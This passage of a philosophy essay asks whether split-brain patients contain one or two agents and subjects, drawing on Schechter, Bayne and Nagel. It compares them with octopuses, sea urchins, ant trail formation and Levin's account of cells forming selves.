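It is harder to say what R and L are committed to, because each might be trying to make the whole patient's beliefs and actions consistent, depending on what it takes itself to be.

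### What R and L take themselves to be

Schechter makes three observations about how R and L think of themselves and each other:

- They do not recognise each other's existence.
- Each identifies with the whole subject.
- Neither can tell itself from the other.

Schechter's main evidence is how the patients talk. She points out that L says "I" about whatever either L or R has done. L may ask "Why did I do that?" about something R did, or suggest "I must have done it unconsciously", but never says "She did it" or tells the experimenter to ask the right hemisphere. There is less evidence about R, which can't produce whole sentences in the patients studied. Schechter mentions that one early patient of van Wagenen's briefly referred to herself in the third person after her operation, but this is not the usual pattern.

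Schechter attributes the third observation to the shared body. Ordinarily, a person can feel one body from the inside and move it just by intending to, but can only look at or touch other people's bodies. This difference lets people tell themselves from others without any theory. R and L can use it to distinguish the whole patient from other people, but not to distinguish themselves from each other, because the body that R feels and moves is also L's.

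The overlap is partial. L might notice that it cannot feel the left hand properly and that the hand sometimes does things L did not intend. But L would more naturally conclude that the hand was faulty than that somebody else was using it. Schechter compares this with addiction. People with addictions may quit and start again several times within hours, yet they ask what is wrong with them rather than suppose that a second thinker shares their body. The split-brain patients had also had severe epilepsy, so they were used to losing control, and they knew that a surgeon had operated on their brains.

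A sceptic could offer the simpler explanation that L doesn't recognise R because there is only one thinker. Schechter accepts that this is a serious challenge. But if her explanation is right, we should expect patients to say "I" about everything they do whether they contain one thinker or two, so the way they speak is only weak evidence for either number.

Her second observation makes a stronger case for one agent on Rovane's view. When L looks at the dollar sign and says "I must have drawn it by mistake", L is trying to reconcile the drawing with its other beliefs about itself, which it would not do with a stranger's drawing. If R does the same, both are trying to make the whole patient's beliefs and actions consistent.

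But there would still be two attempts to do this, each using only some of the patient's information. When R weighs the reasons for an action, it does not consider what L alone has seen, and L cannot consider what R has decided. Rovane requires commitment rather than success, so the patient may still pass her test. But he may have one commitment, carried out badly, or two commitments concerning the same body. The observation that R and L both identify with him fits either possibility.

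### Whether R and L could cooperate

If Schechter's observations are correct, R and L do not cooperate in Bratman's sense. R could intend that they do something partly because of L's intention only if R thought of L as having intentions of its own. They also could not have common knowledge of their intentions or be committed to helping each other. They might still respond to each other's movements. For example, L can steady the table when the left hand reaches for a cup, but L would regard this as helping itself.

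Gilbert's conditions fail too, since R and L cannot express readiness to each other if neither knows the other exists. When the left hand unbuttons a shirt, L may be annoyed with the hand but cannot rebuke R for breaking a commitment. Schechter says R can no more feel shy in front of L than she can in front of her left hand.

R might recognise L without being able to tell us. When a finger of the left hand writes on the right hand, it looks as if R knows that somebody there needs the information. The repaired version of Hurley's test is whether a sender treats the recipient as another agent, so by that test R's recognition of L, if we could establish it, would be evidence of two agents. But it would not be enough for cooperation in Bratman's sense, because L does not recognise R and common knowledge requires recognition on both sides. Similarly, a father who secretly steadies his daughter's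 bicycle is helping her, but they are not jointly keeping it upright, because she thinks she is riding alone.

R and L might learn to cooperate. In the comments on Schechter's blog post, Roelofs wondered what a split-brain patient would make of a book arguing that two thinkers shared his body. He might try to detect the other thinker in the movements of his hand, then ask which of the two he was. Schechter allows that R and L could presumably tell themselves apart on theoretical grounds. If both understood and believed the theory, they could begin to treat cues as messages and perhaps agree on a code. J.W.'s guessing game shows that a patient can learn signals between his hemispheres, but it doesn't show that J.W. thought of them as passing between two agents.

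Some philosophers define cooperation less strictly, without requiring a shared intention. If cooperation means only that each party helps to bring about something the other wants, R and L cooperate whenever they get the patient dressed. The word would then describe the result of their coordination and wouldn't imply that either knew about the other.

### Two agents who do not know about each other

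Two agents can in principle coordinate without cooperating. Suppose two bookkeepers keep the same ledger, one by day and the other by night, and each believes she is the only one. When either finds an entry she can't remember making, she blames her memory, checks the figures and carries on. They keep the books in good order for years. The two agents influence each other through the ledger, but neither intends to do anything with the other or has made a commitment to her.

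Both bookkeepers also identify with the person who keeps the whole ledger, but this does not make them one agent, and the same could be true of R and L. The comparison is limited because, unlike R and L, each bookkeeper has their own body and a life away from the ledger. We already know that the bookkeepers decide separately, whereas Schechter has to argue that R and L do. Her observations show how two agents in one body could fail to cooperate, but not that there are two agents.

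If there are, the patient as a whole might also be an agent. A court can be an agent even though each of its judges is one too, and List and Pettit's argument from voting doesn't require the judges to think of one another as partners. Schechter herself thinks of a split-brain subject as a kind of group entity, though not the kind whose members recognise one another as distinct thinkers. On this view there could be three agents: R, L and the whole patient.

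To support this count, we would want evidence that the patient has attitudes that depend on both R and L without simply repeating the attitudes of either, as a court can have a verdict that most of its judges reject. Both hemispheres contributed to J.W.'s drawing of a dog on top of a fire, and perhaps neither had planned it, but an unplanned picture is not yet a judgement or a decision. Better evidence would be a stable policy that guided the patient's actions even when it conflicted with what R and L each preferred.

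## Animals and colonies whose parts coordinate without a centre

R, L and the whole patient are all plausible candidates for having beliefs and making decisions. Many animals also have parts that coordinate, but nobody thinks of those parts as persons. These animals therefore show how the criteria work when the candidates do not resemble us.

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used to say that when a dog runs, the dog moves its legs, but when a sea urchin runs, "the legs move the sea urchin". Futility Closet's *Getting Around* (2021) quotes an account of the experiment behind this remark. Uexküll broke a sea urchin in half and sandpapered the inner sides of its shell, which according to the account removed the whole nervous system. He then joined the halves with a spring clasp. The spines still moved in coordination, and the sea urchin still fled from a starfish as usual.

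The account probably exaggerates what he removed, because sea urchins also have a network of nerves on the outside of the shell, which sandpaper on the inside would not reach. But a clasp would not reconnect nerves across the break, so either the halves influenced each other by movement and touch, or each responded to the starfish separately. If they responded separately, the starfish caused both responses and the halves did not coordinate with each other.

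Uexküll called an organ with its own complete path from sensing to moving a "reflex person", and the sea urchin a "reflex republic". Science-Education-Research's *reflexes can operate in peaceful republics* quotes him as saying that these organs work completely independently of one another. Yet the pincers on the shell, which grab anything else that approaches, never attack the animal's own soft feet. This requires no agreement among the organs, as long as something about the feet means they don't trigger the pincers.

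He may have underestimated how closely the parts of such animals are connected. Brittle stars, relatives of sea urchins, have a ring of nerves around the mouth that links each arm to its two neighbours. *A brittle star-like robot capable of immediately adapting to unexpected physical damage* describes how a moving brittle star's arms take on different roles depending on their position relative to the direction of travel. One arm acts as the centre limb, two as forelimbs and two as hindlimbs, without a sophisticated central controller. Paganos, Ullrich-Lüter and colleagues, in *Single-nucleus profiling highlights the all-brain echinoderm nervous system*, found that young sea urchins have nerve cells throughout the body that are related to those of vertebrates.

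An animal can therefore lack a centre and still have direct connections between its parts. A brittle star would count as one system by Hurley's criteria, since its arms coordinate automatically, and if we applied Schechter's test we would find plenty of influence that does not pass through behaviour. But Hurley was asking how consciousness divides, and Schechter how percepts, beliefs and intentions interact. If a brittle star has none of these, it has no mind, and we could not learn this from either criterion. The criteria help us to divide up minds once we have some reason to think that there are any.

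### One brain and eight arms

An octopus has a centre, but most of its nervous system lies outside it. Carls-Diamante (2022), in *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?*, puts the total at 500 million neurons and gives these figures for the parts:

| Part | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Brain | 45–50 million |
| Two optic lobes, which process vision | 120–180 million |
| Eight arms | 350 million |

The figures are rough. They add up to slightly more than 500 million, and she also gives the arms' share as three-fifths, which would be 300 million. If the higher figure is right, each arm has about 44 million neurons, almost as many as the brain. Only about 30,000 nerve fibres connect the brain, the optic lobes and the arms, whereas Sperry estimated that the human corpus callosum has over 200 million.

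For up to three hours after a researcher cuts off an octopus's arm, its suckers grasp whatever touches them, and more strongly than those of an intact animal. If the researcher pricks the arm with a needle, the skin flinches, the arm pulls away, and the suckers turn towards the needle. Electrical stimulation or touch can also make a severed arm move almost exactly like the arm of an intact octopus. Carls-Diamante concludes that the brain selects and starts an action while the arm contains the instructions for carrying it out.

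The brain also seems to have no detailed map of the body. Researchers who stimulated the areas that control movement made several arms move in the same way, but could not make one particular arm move alone. *Lessons for Robotics From the Control Architecture of the Octopus* adds that octopuses failed to learn to tell objects apart by weight, which suggests that some of what an arm senses never reaches the brain.

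These findings raise the question of whether an octopus can direct a single arm at all. Gutnick, Byrne and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Octopus vulgaris uses visual information to determine the location of its arm*, using a maze with three compartments, one of them visually marked. To get the food, the octopus had to put one arm up a tube and into the marked compartment. The arm had to leave the water on the way, so the octopus could not find the food by its chemical traces.

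According to NeuroDojo's *hand hand hand hand hand hand hand hand* (2011), six of the seven octopuses learned the task, and each needed at least 60 trials. When the researchers blacked out the maze, the trained animals did no better than chance, so information from the eyes was guiding the arm.

This leaves open how the brain kept track of where the arm was. The octopus could have watched its arm, as Sperry's subject looks at the paper to find out what his left hand has drawn. Part of the coordination would then have passed through the environment. Kuba points out in *Use of Peripheral Sensory Information for Central Nervous Control of Arm Movement* (2020) that the earlier study had not established whether the animals used information from the arm itself.

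Gutnick, Kuba and colleagues therefore built Y-shaped mazes with opaque walls, which hid both the arm and the food. OIST's *Do octopuses’ arms have a mind of their own?*, an account by the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, describes two versions:

- In one, the food was always available on the same side, left or right. Five of six octopuses learned which way to push the arm.
- In the other, one branch was rough and one was smooth, and the texture showed where the food was. Five of another six octopuses learned this, whichever side the correct texture was on.

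Both branches of the direction maze contained food, but a net blocked it on the wrong side. The octopuses used fast, straight movements in that maze and slower, searching movements in the texture maze, where an arm might feel one branch and then switch to the other.

In both versions, octopuses that had learned the task could also do it with arms they had not used before. Gutnick concludes that the learning takes place in the brain, which makes the information available to every arm. The transfer shows that the learning was not confined to one arm, but it does not show where the octopus stores what it has learned, because a ring of nerve fibres joins the arms at their bases. The opaque walls blocked a route through the environment, as the metal cap did for Gazzaniga's monkeys, but here the animals succeeded without that route.

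### Whether an arm could have a mind

Gutnick rejects the description of octopuses as having nine brains, preferring "one brain and eight very clever arms". Carls-Diamante accepts Godfrey-Smith's description of the intact animal as a "coherent agent". But she raises the possibility that each arm also has a simple consciousness of its own, consisting of direct awareness of what it touches.

Carls-Diamante appeals to Godfrey-Smith's view that sensing and action "mark the boundaries of a mind". An octopus arm has its own sensors and muscles, and these stay linked even when the arm is severed. She thinks an arm is easier to mark off in this way than a hemisphere of a split brain. She proposes that the arms' experiences might ordinarily join with the brain's in one consciousness, and that an arm would have a separate consciousness only after it was cut off. She compares this with split-brain patients,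 who show signs of two minds mostly in experiments.

Her other argument draws on Ezequiel Morsella's theory that conscious states help settle conflicts between parts of the brain that would move the muscles in different directions. An octopus arm can bend or twist at any point, so it has more movements to reconcile than a limb with bones. This might explain what purpose consciousness would serve in an octopus. It isn't a reason to place that consciousness in each arm, because conflicts also arise between arms, and something that connects the arms would have to settle those.

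The behaviour of severed arms is weak evidence too. A person's lower leg kicks when a doctor taps the knee, but few people conclude that the lower spinal cord is conscious. The comparison shows that a link between sensing and moving is not enough to establish consciousness. It does not refute Carls-Diamante, who calls her own proposal largely speculative, because an octopus arm is far more complex than this reflex. *Cephalopod Behavior* traces her view to the assumption that an animal's consciousness has the same structure as its nervous system. Someone who rejects that assumption can accept her account of the anatomy and still think that the octopus has one mind.

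Schechter's test requires each candidate to be complex enough to think even if the other did not exist. A severed arm grasps and withdraws, but nobody has shown that it forms beliefs or makes decisions. Even if an arm did think, the maze results would count against its being a separate thinker, because what an octopus learns with one arm affects what it does with the others, and the information need not travel through movements that the other arms can sense. There are too few fibres for the brain to supervise every sucker, but one agent need not supervise all its parts, just as a person does not supervise her retinas.

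### How ants settle on a branch

Ants don't share a nervous system, so they have to influence each other through their surroundings. One way they do this is called stigmergy, a form of coordination in which a trace left in the environment by one individual prompts the next action, by the same individual or another. The zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the word in 1959 to describe how termites build, with the work already done prompting more work. Many ants leave a chemical called a trail pheromone as they walk, and other ants tend to follow it.

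Jean-Louis Deneubourg and colleagues studied this in Argentine ants with a bridge that split into two branches between the nest and a food source. In their model, the chance that the next ant takes branch A depends on how many ants have already used each branch:

P(A) = (k + A)ⁿ ÷ ((k + A)ⁿ + (k + B)ⁿ)

Here A and B are the numbers of earlier passages along the two branches. The number k reflects how readily ants take an unmarked branch, so if k is large, many ants must pass before the marks make much difference. The number n determines how strongly the ants respond to a difference between the branches. Suppose k is 20, n is 2, and 30 ants have taken A while 10 have taken B:

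(20 + 30)² ÷ ((20 + 30)² + (20 + 10)²) = 2,500 ÷ 3,400 ≈ 0.74

The next ant is therefore about three times as likely to take A as B. The same lead matters more as traffic builds up:

| Passages on A | Passages on B | A's share so far | Chance that the next ant takes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None | 0.50 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 60 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 120 | 40 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

When n is 2 and A is ahead, the chance that the next ant takes A exceeds A's share so far if A × B is greater than k², which is 400 here. After 30 passages on A and 10 on B, the product is only 300. The next ant will probably take A and raise A's share a little, but if it takes B, the share falls by more, so on average the share falls very slightly. After 60 passages on A and 20 on B, the product is 1,200, and A's share grows on average. If the branches are equally long, a few chance decisions early on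 can lead most of the ants to end up on one of them.

If one branch is shorter, the ants that happen to take it reach the food first. When they start back, the short branch already has marks at the far end, while the ants on the long branch have yet to arrive. The early ants are therefore more likely to return the way they came, which adds more marks. The short branch's lead grows because ants tend to follow the more heavily marked branch, although no ant has compared the two lengths.

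*Individual Rules for Trail Pattern Formation in Argentine Ants (Linepithema humile)* relates Deneubourg's formula to a simpler rule for a single ant, which repeatedly moves left or right with probabilities that depend on the pheromone on each side. Real ants also respond to the angles at which branches leave a fork. In *Effect of Trail Bifurcation Asymmetry and Pheromone Presence or Absence*, ants of another species, *Lasius niger*, came to a fork with equal pheromone on both branches. When the branches left at equal angles, 47% of the ants took the right one. When one branch went straight ahead and the other turned off at 90 degrees, 73% went straight ahead. To test the effect of branch length, an experimenter must therefore make both branches leave the fork at the same angle.

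Ants also respond to meeting each other. *Ant Lasius niger joining one-way trails go against the flow* reports that single ants usually went against the flow when they joined a trail on which all the others were walking one way. They did so in 28 of 33 trials when the traffic was heading away from the nest, and in 47 of 63 when it was heading back. With pheromone but no other ants, the proportions fell to 34 of 55 and 25 of 52. So an ant can get information from a passing ant that the pheromone does not provide, though this information still reaches it through its senses.

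### What "the colony chose the short branch" explains

The rule for single ants does not include length, so to explain the result from that rule, we have to add how long each branch takes to cross and track how the marks build up. A complete account of this kind would explain why a particular ant turned left at a particular moment. It would also include many details that made no difference to the outcome, such as which ant went first.

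Saying "the colony chose the short branch" leaves out these details and describes a pattern that holds across many colonies with different histories. Someone who knows only that colonies usually end up on the shorter route can predict where the traffic will be tomorrow without tracking any ants. This advantage might be enough to make the colony an agent according to Dennett's intentional stance, in which we treat a thing as a rational agent in order to predict its behaviour.

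But "chose" suggests more than a reliable result. Sarah would have gone somewhere other than the kitchen if she had believed the bread was there. If a colony took the short branch because it was short, we would expect something similar when a better route appears. Suppose the short branch opens only after 100 ants have crossed the long one. According to the model, the chance that the next ant takes the short branch is:

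20² ÷ (20² + 120²) = 400 ÷ 14,800 ≈ 0.03

So about 97% of ants would keep to the long branch, and each would add more pheromone to it. The colony "chooses" the short branch when both branches open together, but not when the short one opens late. The ants' rule explains both results. Saying that the colony chooses the short branch explains only the first, unless we add that the colony is slow to change its mind, which merely describes the second. The formula ignores that pheromone fades, so real ants might eventually switch. If they reliably switched whenever a shorter route opened, regardless of earlier traffic, that would be better evidence that the colony chooses.

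On List and Pettit's account, a court counts as an agent by keeping its judgements consistent. A colony that settles on one branch of a forked path has only avoided splitting its traffic, and it may have no other judgements for this one to be consistent with.

It is also unclear where one colony ends. Argentine ants form supercolonies of up to 100 million workers with many queens. For *Experimental investigation of ant traffic under crowded conditions*, researchers made 35 colonies by weighing out between 400 and 25,600 ants for each. If every group of ants that can settle on a trail is an agent, the researchers created 35 agents by dividing up ants. That isn't absurd, since people can create companies by signing forms, but the number of agents would then depend on how the ants were grouped, and we would have no reason to expect each group to have lasting aims of its own.

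### Cells that share their signals

Michael Levin, a biologist who studies how bodies grow, proposes a way many small agents could become one. *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (Levin 2019) defines a self by the goals its parts work together to reach. Levin means "goal" in the engineering sense, in which a thermostat has one, and makes no claim about consciousness. One of his examples is a tadpole whose eyes and jaws experimenters have put in the wrong places. The organs move along unusual paths until they form a largely normal frog's face, and then they stop. A face is far larger than any single cell, so Levin attributes the goal to the cells as a group.

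His account of how cells form such a group depends on gap junctions, which are channels that connect the inside of one cell with the inside of its neighbour. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, he compares two ways in which a cell might receive a signal:

1. A neighbour releases a chemical, which attaches to a receptor on the cell's surface. The signal has plainly come from outside, so the cell can treat it as news about its surroundings.
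2. Damage raises the level of calcium in a neighbour, and the calcium spreads through a gap junction. Nothing about the calcium marks where it came from, so the receiving cell reacts as if the damage had happened to it.

The second cell in effect has a false memory of being damaged, though the memory is true of the two cells taken together. Levin thinks this kind of sharing partly erases the boundaries between cells and produces a larger self. According to *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, the cells are no less selfish than before, but each now serves a larger self.

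Cancer would be the reverse of this process. Levin reports that gap junctions close as cells become cancerous, and he suggests that an isolated cell then treats the rest of the body as its surroundings. In tadpoles, researchers made normal pigment cells behave like a spreading cancer by changing the voltage of certain cells. By changing voltage in the opposite direction, they also prevented tumours that cancer-causing genes would normally produce. These experiments are good evidence that electrical signals affect whether cells grow as parts of a body, but they don't show that the cells formed a self, since someone who thinks cells have no goals could accept every result.

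### Comparing Levin's proposal with direct interaction

Levin and Schechter both care about the route a signal takes. Schechter asks whether one mental state affects another directly, rather than through action and perception, and Levin asks whether a signal reaches a cell's interior without arriving from outside. But Levin's proposal also concerns what the receiver can tell, which does not always vary with the route.

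| | How the parts influence each other | Whether the receiver can tell whose signal it is |
|---|---|---|
| Cells with gap junctions | From inside to inside | No, according to Levin |
| Ants on a trail | By marks that other ants sense | The mark comes from outside but need not show which ant left it |
| R and L in a split-brain patient | Mainly by movement and sensation | No, if each takes the whole patient's acts for its own |

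Schechter's account of R and L is the clearest counterexample to the idea that losing track of whose act it was is enough to produce a larger self. L claims R's drawing of the dollar sign as its own mistake, even though the signal reached L through the environment. If losing track in this way were enough, R and L would already form a larger self, whether or not they decide separately. The two bookkeepers who shared a ledger would form one too, but they are clearly two agents.

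Levin could reply that losing track matters only when signals travel through direct channels, but direct channels do not always pool the information they carry. *Information Flow through a Model of the C. elegans Klinotaxis Circuit* describes a computer model of the nerve cells that steer a small worm. In one pair of cells joined by a gap junction, the left and right cells carried different amounts of information, and blocking the junction did not change this. In another pair, the junction evened out the amounts, and blocking it made them uneven. The result comes from a model, not a living worm, but it shows that a gap junction can connect two cells without pooling their information.

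Levin writes that too much sharing produces a "homogenous soup", in which the parts no longer do different jobs. He also counts termite colonies and films of bacteria among his larger selves, although termites have no gap junctions with each other and bacteria in such films coordinate by waves of ions outside their cells. On his view, then, direct channels are one way of forming a self, and the shared goal matters most. This makes his proposal more flexible but less useful for counting selves, because we need to know which goals belong to the whole before we can say that there is a whole.

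Levin's examples also weaken the case for treating a uniform outcome as evidence of a direct connection. When experimenters disturb the process that establishes an embryo's left and right sides, the result becomes random, but all the cells in a region take on the same identity. Levin calls this a group decision. Ants on a bridge with two equal branches can also reach a nearly uniform result from a random start, using only marks on the ground.

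Both criteria face a further difficulty. Most signals between nerve cells in the human brain are chemicals that one cell releases and another detects with receptors on its surface. In Levin's terms these signals arrive from outside, so an ordinary brain might seem to be many separate selves. He can answer that the signals come from outside each cell but stay inside the brain, and he accepts that selves can contain smaller selves. But then whether a signal counts as internal depends on which self we mean.

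The same question arises when we apply Schechter's test to the colony. For an ant, leaving pheromone is an action and detecting it is perception, so ants affect each other only indirectly. If the colony is an agent, the trail could be part of its memory, and an ant's following the trail could be a step in the colony's processing. We can't rule this out on the ground that ants affect each other indirectly, because calling the effect indirect already assumes that each ant is the one acting and perceiving.

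Schechter has a better reply than Levin, because her test also requires states of the right kinds. To count the colony as a thinker, we would have to find states in it that work as percepts and beliefs do, with regular relations between them like those in a single mind. A trail resembles a belief in that it guides what ants do next. But in Deneubourg's model the trail responds only to traffic, and if it leads along the longer branch, nothing in the colony registers the mistake.

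## Whether one agent has one point of view

Establishing that a split-brain patient is one agent would not settle whether he has one point of view. The answer might depend on whether we mean the point of view from which he weighs reasons or the one from which he has experiences.

Suppose a woman is waiting to cross a road. She sees a van, hears its horn and knows that the shop opposite closes at six. All of this bears on her decision whether to cross now. Her rational point of view consists of the reasons that bear together on her decisions, and her experiential point of view consists of the experiences she has together. The two only partly overlap. An itch on her ankle is part of her experience, although it gives her no reason to cross or wait. Her knowledge of the closing time can give her a reason even if it adds nothing to how the moment feels.

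Hurley gives another reason to keep them apart. We use contradictions to separate experiences. Nobody can be aware of just one point of light that is both red and green, so if a patient says that he sees a single red light and also indicates that he sees a single green one, we conclude that the two experiences are separate or that one of them is not conscious. But consistency isn't enough to show that experiences are joined. Two strangers watching the same red light have separate experiences, even though those experiences are consistent.

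### Availability and felt togetherness

Access unity concerns what information is available together, while phenomenal unity concerns how things feel. Bayne (2008), in *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome*, describes tasting coffee while a word is on the tip of one's tongue. There is something it is like to taste the coffee, something it is like to search for the word, and something it is like to do both at once. Two experiences are phenomenally unified if there is something it is like to have them together. On Bayne's definition, a person's consciousness is unified at a time if a single overall experience includes every experience she has then.

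Access unity and phenomenal unity usually go together, but Bayne describes two experiments in which they may come apart:

- An experimenter asks three-year-olds to sort cards by colour, then tells them to sort by animal instead. They usually carry on sorting by colour, yet they answer correctly when the experimenter asks what they should be doing.
- Adults watch a series of letters, some of which mask others, and press one key if they see a J and another if they don't. When they have to hurry, they tend to press the correct key for a masked J and then immediately apologise for making a mistake.

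In both experiments, information seems to be available for one kind of response but not another, yet nobody would conclude there were two subjects. Bayne admits that these might be slips in performance. He concludes that a lack of access unity is good evidence, but not proof, of a lack of phenomenal unity. Salisbury (2023), in *The Unity of Consciousness and the First-Person Perspective*, is sympathetic to a stronger view, on which experiences a person has together must also be available together. If that is right, a patient who cannot use two experiences together does not have them together.

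### Inferring subjects from agents, and agents from subjects

We normally assume that one agent is also one subject. Someone who wanted to defend this assumption could argue as follows:

1. If a system is one agent, the information it acts on can bear together on its decisions.
2. Information that can bear together on a decision has access unity.
3. Experiences whose contents have access unity also have phenomenal unity.
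4. Experiences that have phenomenal unity belong to a single point of view.
5. So one agent has one experiential point of view.

Premise 1 is too strong if it covers everything an agent knows. A man may know that his train leaves at seven and that the ticket office opens at eight, but not connect the two facts until he is standing outside the office. Rovane's standard, a commitment to overall rational unity, allows for such lapses. A weaker premise, that most of what an agent acts on can bear together on its decisions, is reasonable.

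The argument fails at premise 3. When a court finds a man liable, it may rely on what one judge heard from a witness and what another read in a contract. The contents of both experiences are available for the court's decision, but nobody had the two experiences together. We could save the premise by limiting it to information available to a single thinker. But we would then need to know how many thinkers there were before we could use it, and in a split-brain patient that is what we are trying to find out. The patient's hemispheres could both contribute information to a decision, as the judges do, and still support separate experiences.

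Premise 4 looks true by definition, but it assumes that experiences fall into sets that do not overlap. Defenders of partial unity deny this.

The converse argument is that one subject must be one agent, because if a subject has all its experiences together, they are available together, and so they guide a single set of decisions. The card-sorting and masked-letter experiments cast some doubt on the first step. The second step fails for someone awake under a paralysing drug, who may be unable to carry out any decision. It might also fail for R and L, who could share the experience of seeing a glass of wine and still decide separately whether to drink it.

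Someone might reply that deciding is itself an experience. If R and L shared all their experiences, L would be aware of R's decision from the inside, and it would be hard to call the decision only R's. This is a good reply, and it suggests that the converse inference is safer for subjects whose experience includes their own decisions. It has little bearing on subjects who share only what they see and hear.

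### Nagel's five interpretations

Nagel (1971), in *Brain bisection and the unity of consciousness*, began with the ordinary idea that minds come in whole numbers. He considered five interpretations of the split-brain patients and rejected all of them. Salisbury sets out his reasons:

| Interpretation | Nagel's objection |
|---|---|
| One mind in the left hemisphere, and no consciousness in the right | We have no reason to think that the right hemisphere cannot support consciousness |
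| One mind in the left hemisphere, and conscious states in the right that belong to no mind | The same |
| Two minds, one of which can talk | The patient's daily life is too well integrated |
| One mind with dissociated contents from both hemispheres | One mind should be able to notice simple relations between the things it is conscious of |
| One mind in daily life and two during experiments | Only the convenience of the explanation supports a mind's appearing and disappearing |

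Evidence from people who have lost the left hemisphere supports Bayne's treatment of the right hemisphere. He adds that if speech were necessary for consciousness, infants and people who have lost language would not be conscious either.

Nagel concluded that no whole number of minds fits these patients, though he doubted that we could give up counting minds this way. The best argument for his conclusion is that every whole number conflicts with some of the evidence. The weakest part of his case is the principle he used against the fourth interpretation, that a mind "can also experience the simpler relations between them if it attends to the matter". The principle is about access, and someone might have two experiences together without being able to compare them.

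Bayne and Chalmers once suggested, roughly, that a split-brain patient may experience both "key" and "ring" while some bottleneck prevents him from using them together. They relied on George Sperling's experiments, in which people who glimpse a display say they saw more than they can report. *Phenomenal disunities in the split brain* also names Torin Alter as a defender of the view that patients have phenomenal unity without access unity. By 2008, Bayne saw two problems with the suggestion. Sperling's subjects knew they had seen more than they could name, but split-brain patients do not say this. A bottleneck also does not explain why a patient can say "ring" but not "key", since neither word is harder to say.

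Salisbury accepts much of Nagel's conclusion but is less troubled by it. She treats counting minds as a tool for understanding what someone's experience is like, so it may be useful to count a patient as one mind in some contexts and as two in others. This suits many purposes but is less satisfying if the patient has a headache, because it seems that either one subject feels it or two do, regardless of which count we find useful.

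### Two streams

Defenders of the two-streams view hold that a patient's experiences fall into two sets. Experiences within each set are phenomenally unified, and no experience in one set is unified with any experience in the other. Bayne presents what he calls the closure argument for a division of this kind, using the keyring experiment:

1. The patient has an experience of "key" and an experience of "ring".
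2. He has no experience of "key" and "ring" together.
3. If two experiences are phenomenally unified, their subject has an experience of both contents together.
4. So his experiences of "key" and "ring" are not phenomenally unified.

The support for the second premise is that the patient gives no sign, in speech or by hand, of having seen both words. The premise does not depend on his failure to pick out a keyring, since someone could see both words without reading them as one. Bayne finds the third premise highly plausible, though he notes that some philosophers could reject it by treating phenomenal unity as a basic relation that implies nothing about content.

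Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that these two experiences are separate, not that the patient's whole consciousness divides into two completely separate streams. Such a division is doubtful because it would not produce the different mixtures of abilities found in some patients. N.G. could match patterns she felt with her left hand to patterns she saw on her right, but could not match patterns she felt with her right hand to patterns she saw on her left. Bayne also contrasts her with L.B., who could name things on the left but not compare them with things on the right, whereas N.G. could compare them but not name those on the left.

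People who believe in two streams usually explain a patient's normal behaviour outside the laboratory by saying that both streams have much the same content. When he turns his head towards a dog, each stream includes an experience of the dog. Bayne doubts that one subject could have two such experiences at once. Suppose you heard a bell and had two identical visual experiences of a dog, only one of which was unified with the sound. You could not tell which one it was, or even that there were two. Bayne thinks phenomenal unity must make a difference that its subject could in principle notice, and here it would make none.

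This is a serious objection to the view that one subject has both streams. Schechter holds instead that R and L are distinct subjects of experience, so on her view duplicate experiences of a dog are no stranger than two people seeing the same dog. Bayne has some sympathy for this answer, but he assumes for his argument that the patient is one subject.

### One stream that switches sides

The closure argument assumes that the patient is conscious of "key" and "ring" at the same time. Bayne rejects this and proposes that consciousness moves back and forth between the hemispheres, usually following the patient's attention, so that the patient has only one stream. He calls this the switch model and credits it to the neuropsychologist Jerre Levy.

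Levy and her colleagues showed patients pictures that joined half of one face or object to half of another, so that each hemisphere received a different half. On the vast majority of trials, the patient gave one answer, and nothing in his words or expression suggested that the other hemisphere disagreed. Patients tended to respond to the left half when they had to match pictures by appearance and to the right half when they had to match them by function. Levy first thought that both hemispheres had seen something, but later decided that this did not explain the absence of conflict.

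Bayne finds further support in studies of attention. E. L. Teng and Sperry tested six patients who could report letters, digits or dots shown on one side at a time, but missed many when items appeared on both sides at once. Harold Pashler and colleagues concluded that the separated hemispheres cannot select movements independently at the same time. The systems around the thalamus, deep in the brain, also seem important for consciousness, and the surgery does not divide them.

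An obvious objection is that patients rarely report sudden changes in what they experience. Bayne admits he has no full answer, but suggests that switches may be rare outside the laboratory, with the left hemisphere conscious most of the time. He also points out that brain damage can leave people unaware of gaps in their own experience. Edoardo Bisiach and Claudio Luzzatti asked patients who ignored the left side of space to imagine standing in the Piazza del Duomo in Milan and describe it. The patients left out the buildings on their left. When they imagined facing the other way, they named those buildings and left out the ones they had just described, without remarking on the inconsistency.

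Schechter's view explains Levy's results differently. If neither R nor L knows that the other exists, the one that does not respond has nobody to disagree with. It may find that it has given an odd answer. Her view also allows both to be conscious at once, which fits Volz and colleagues' evidence that patients can remember two sequences of patterns at the same time. Bayne could say that one of the sequences was unconscious, or that the patient switched rapidly between them. But the more a patient can do on both sides at once, the less reason we have to think that only one side is conscious. Salisbury likewise judges that Bayne's model fails and that Schechter's account fits the evidence much better.

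The switch model also has trouble with signals between the hemispheres. When the man traces C-A-T on the back of his hand, the tracing and the feeling happen at the same time. If the right hemisphere consciously guides the finger while the left consciously feels the letters, both are conscious at once. Bayne would have to say that consciousness switches during the tracing, perhaps after each letter, or that one hemisphere does its part unconsciously. Either is possible, but we would need evidence for it that is independent of the model.

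Even if the model were true, it would not settle how many agents there are. Consciousness might alternate between the two sides while each side continued to develop its own plans and preferences, in which case the patient would have one stream of experience but two sources of decisions.

### Experiences that overlap

Suppose a patient sees "key" on the left and "ring" on the right while hearing a bell. Perhaps his experience of the bell is unified with his experience of each word, but his experiences of the two words are not unified with each other. His consciousness would then be partially unified. Bayne traces the first explicit version of this model to Lockwood's *Mind, Brain and the Quantum* (1989), though he finds hints of it in earlier work by neuropsychologists.

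The best argument for partial unity is that it fits the evidence without much adjustment. Split-brain patients show too much integration for two completely separate streams and too little for one unified consciousness. A shared mood, for example, could belong with the experiences on both sides. Schechter's *Partial Unity of Consciousness* (2014) offered a preliminary defence of the model, starting from the contrast between how divided patients seem in experiments and how ordinary they seem otherwise. Salisbury counts Schechter among those who reject the model as an interpretation of the split brain, but considers it a live option herself.

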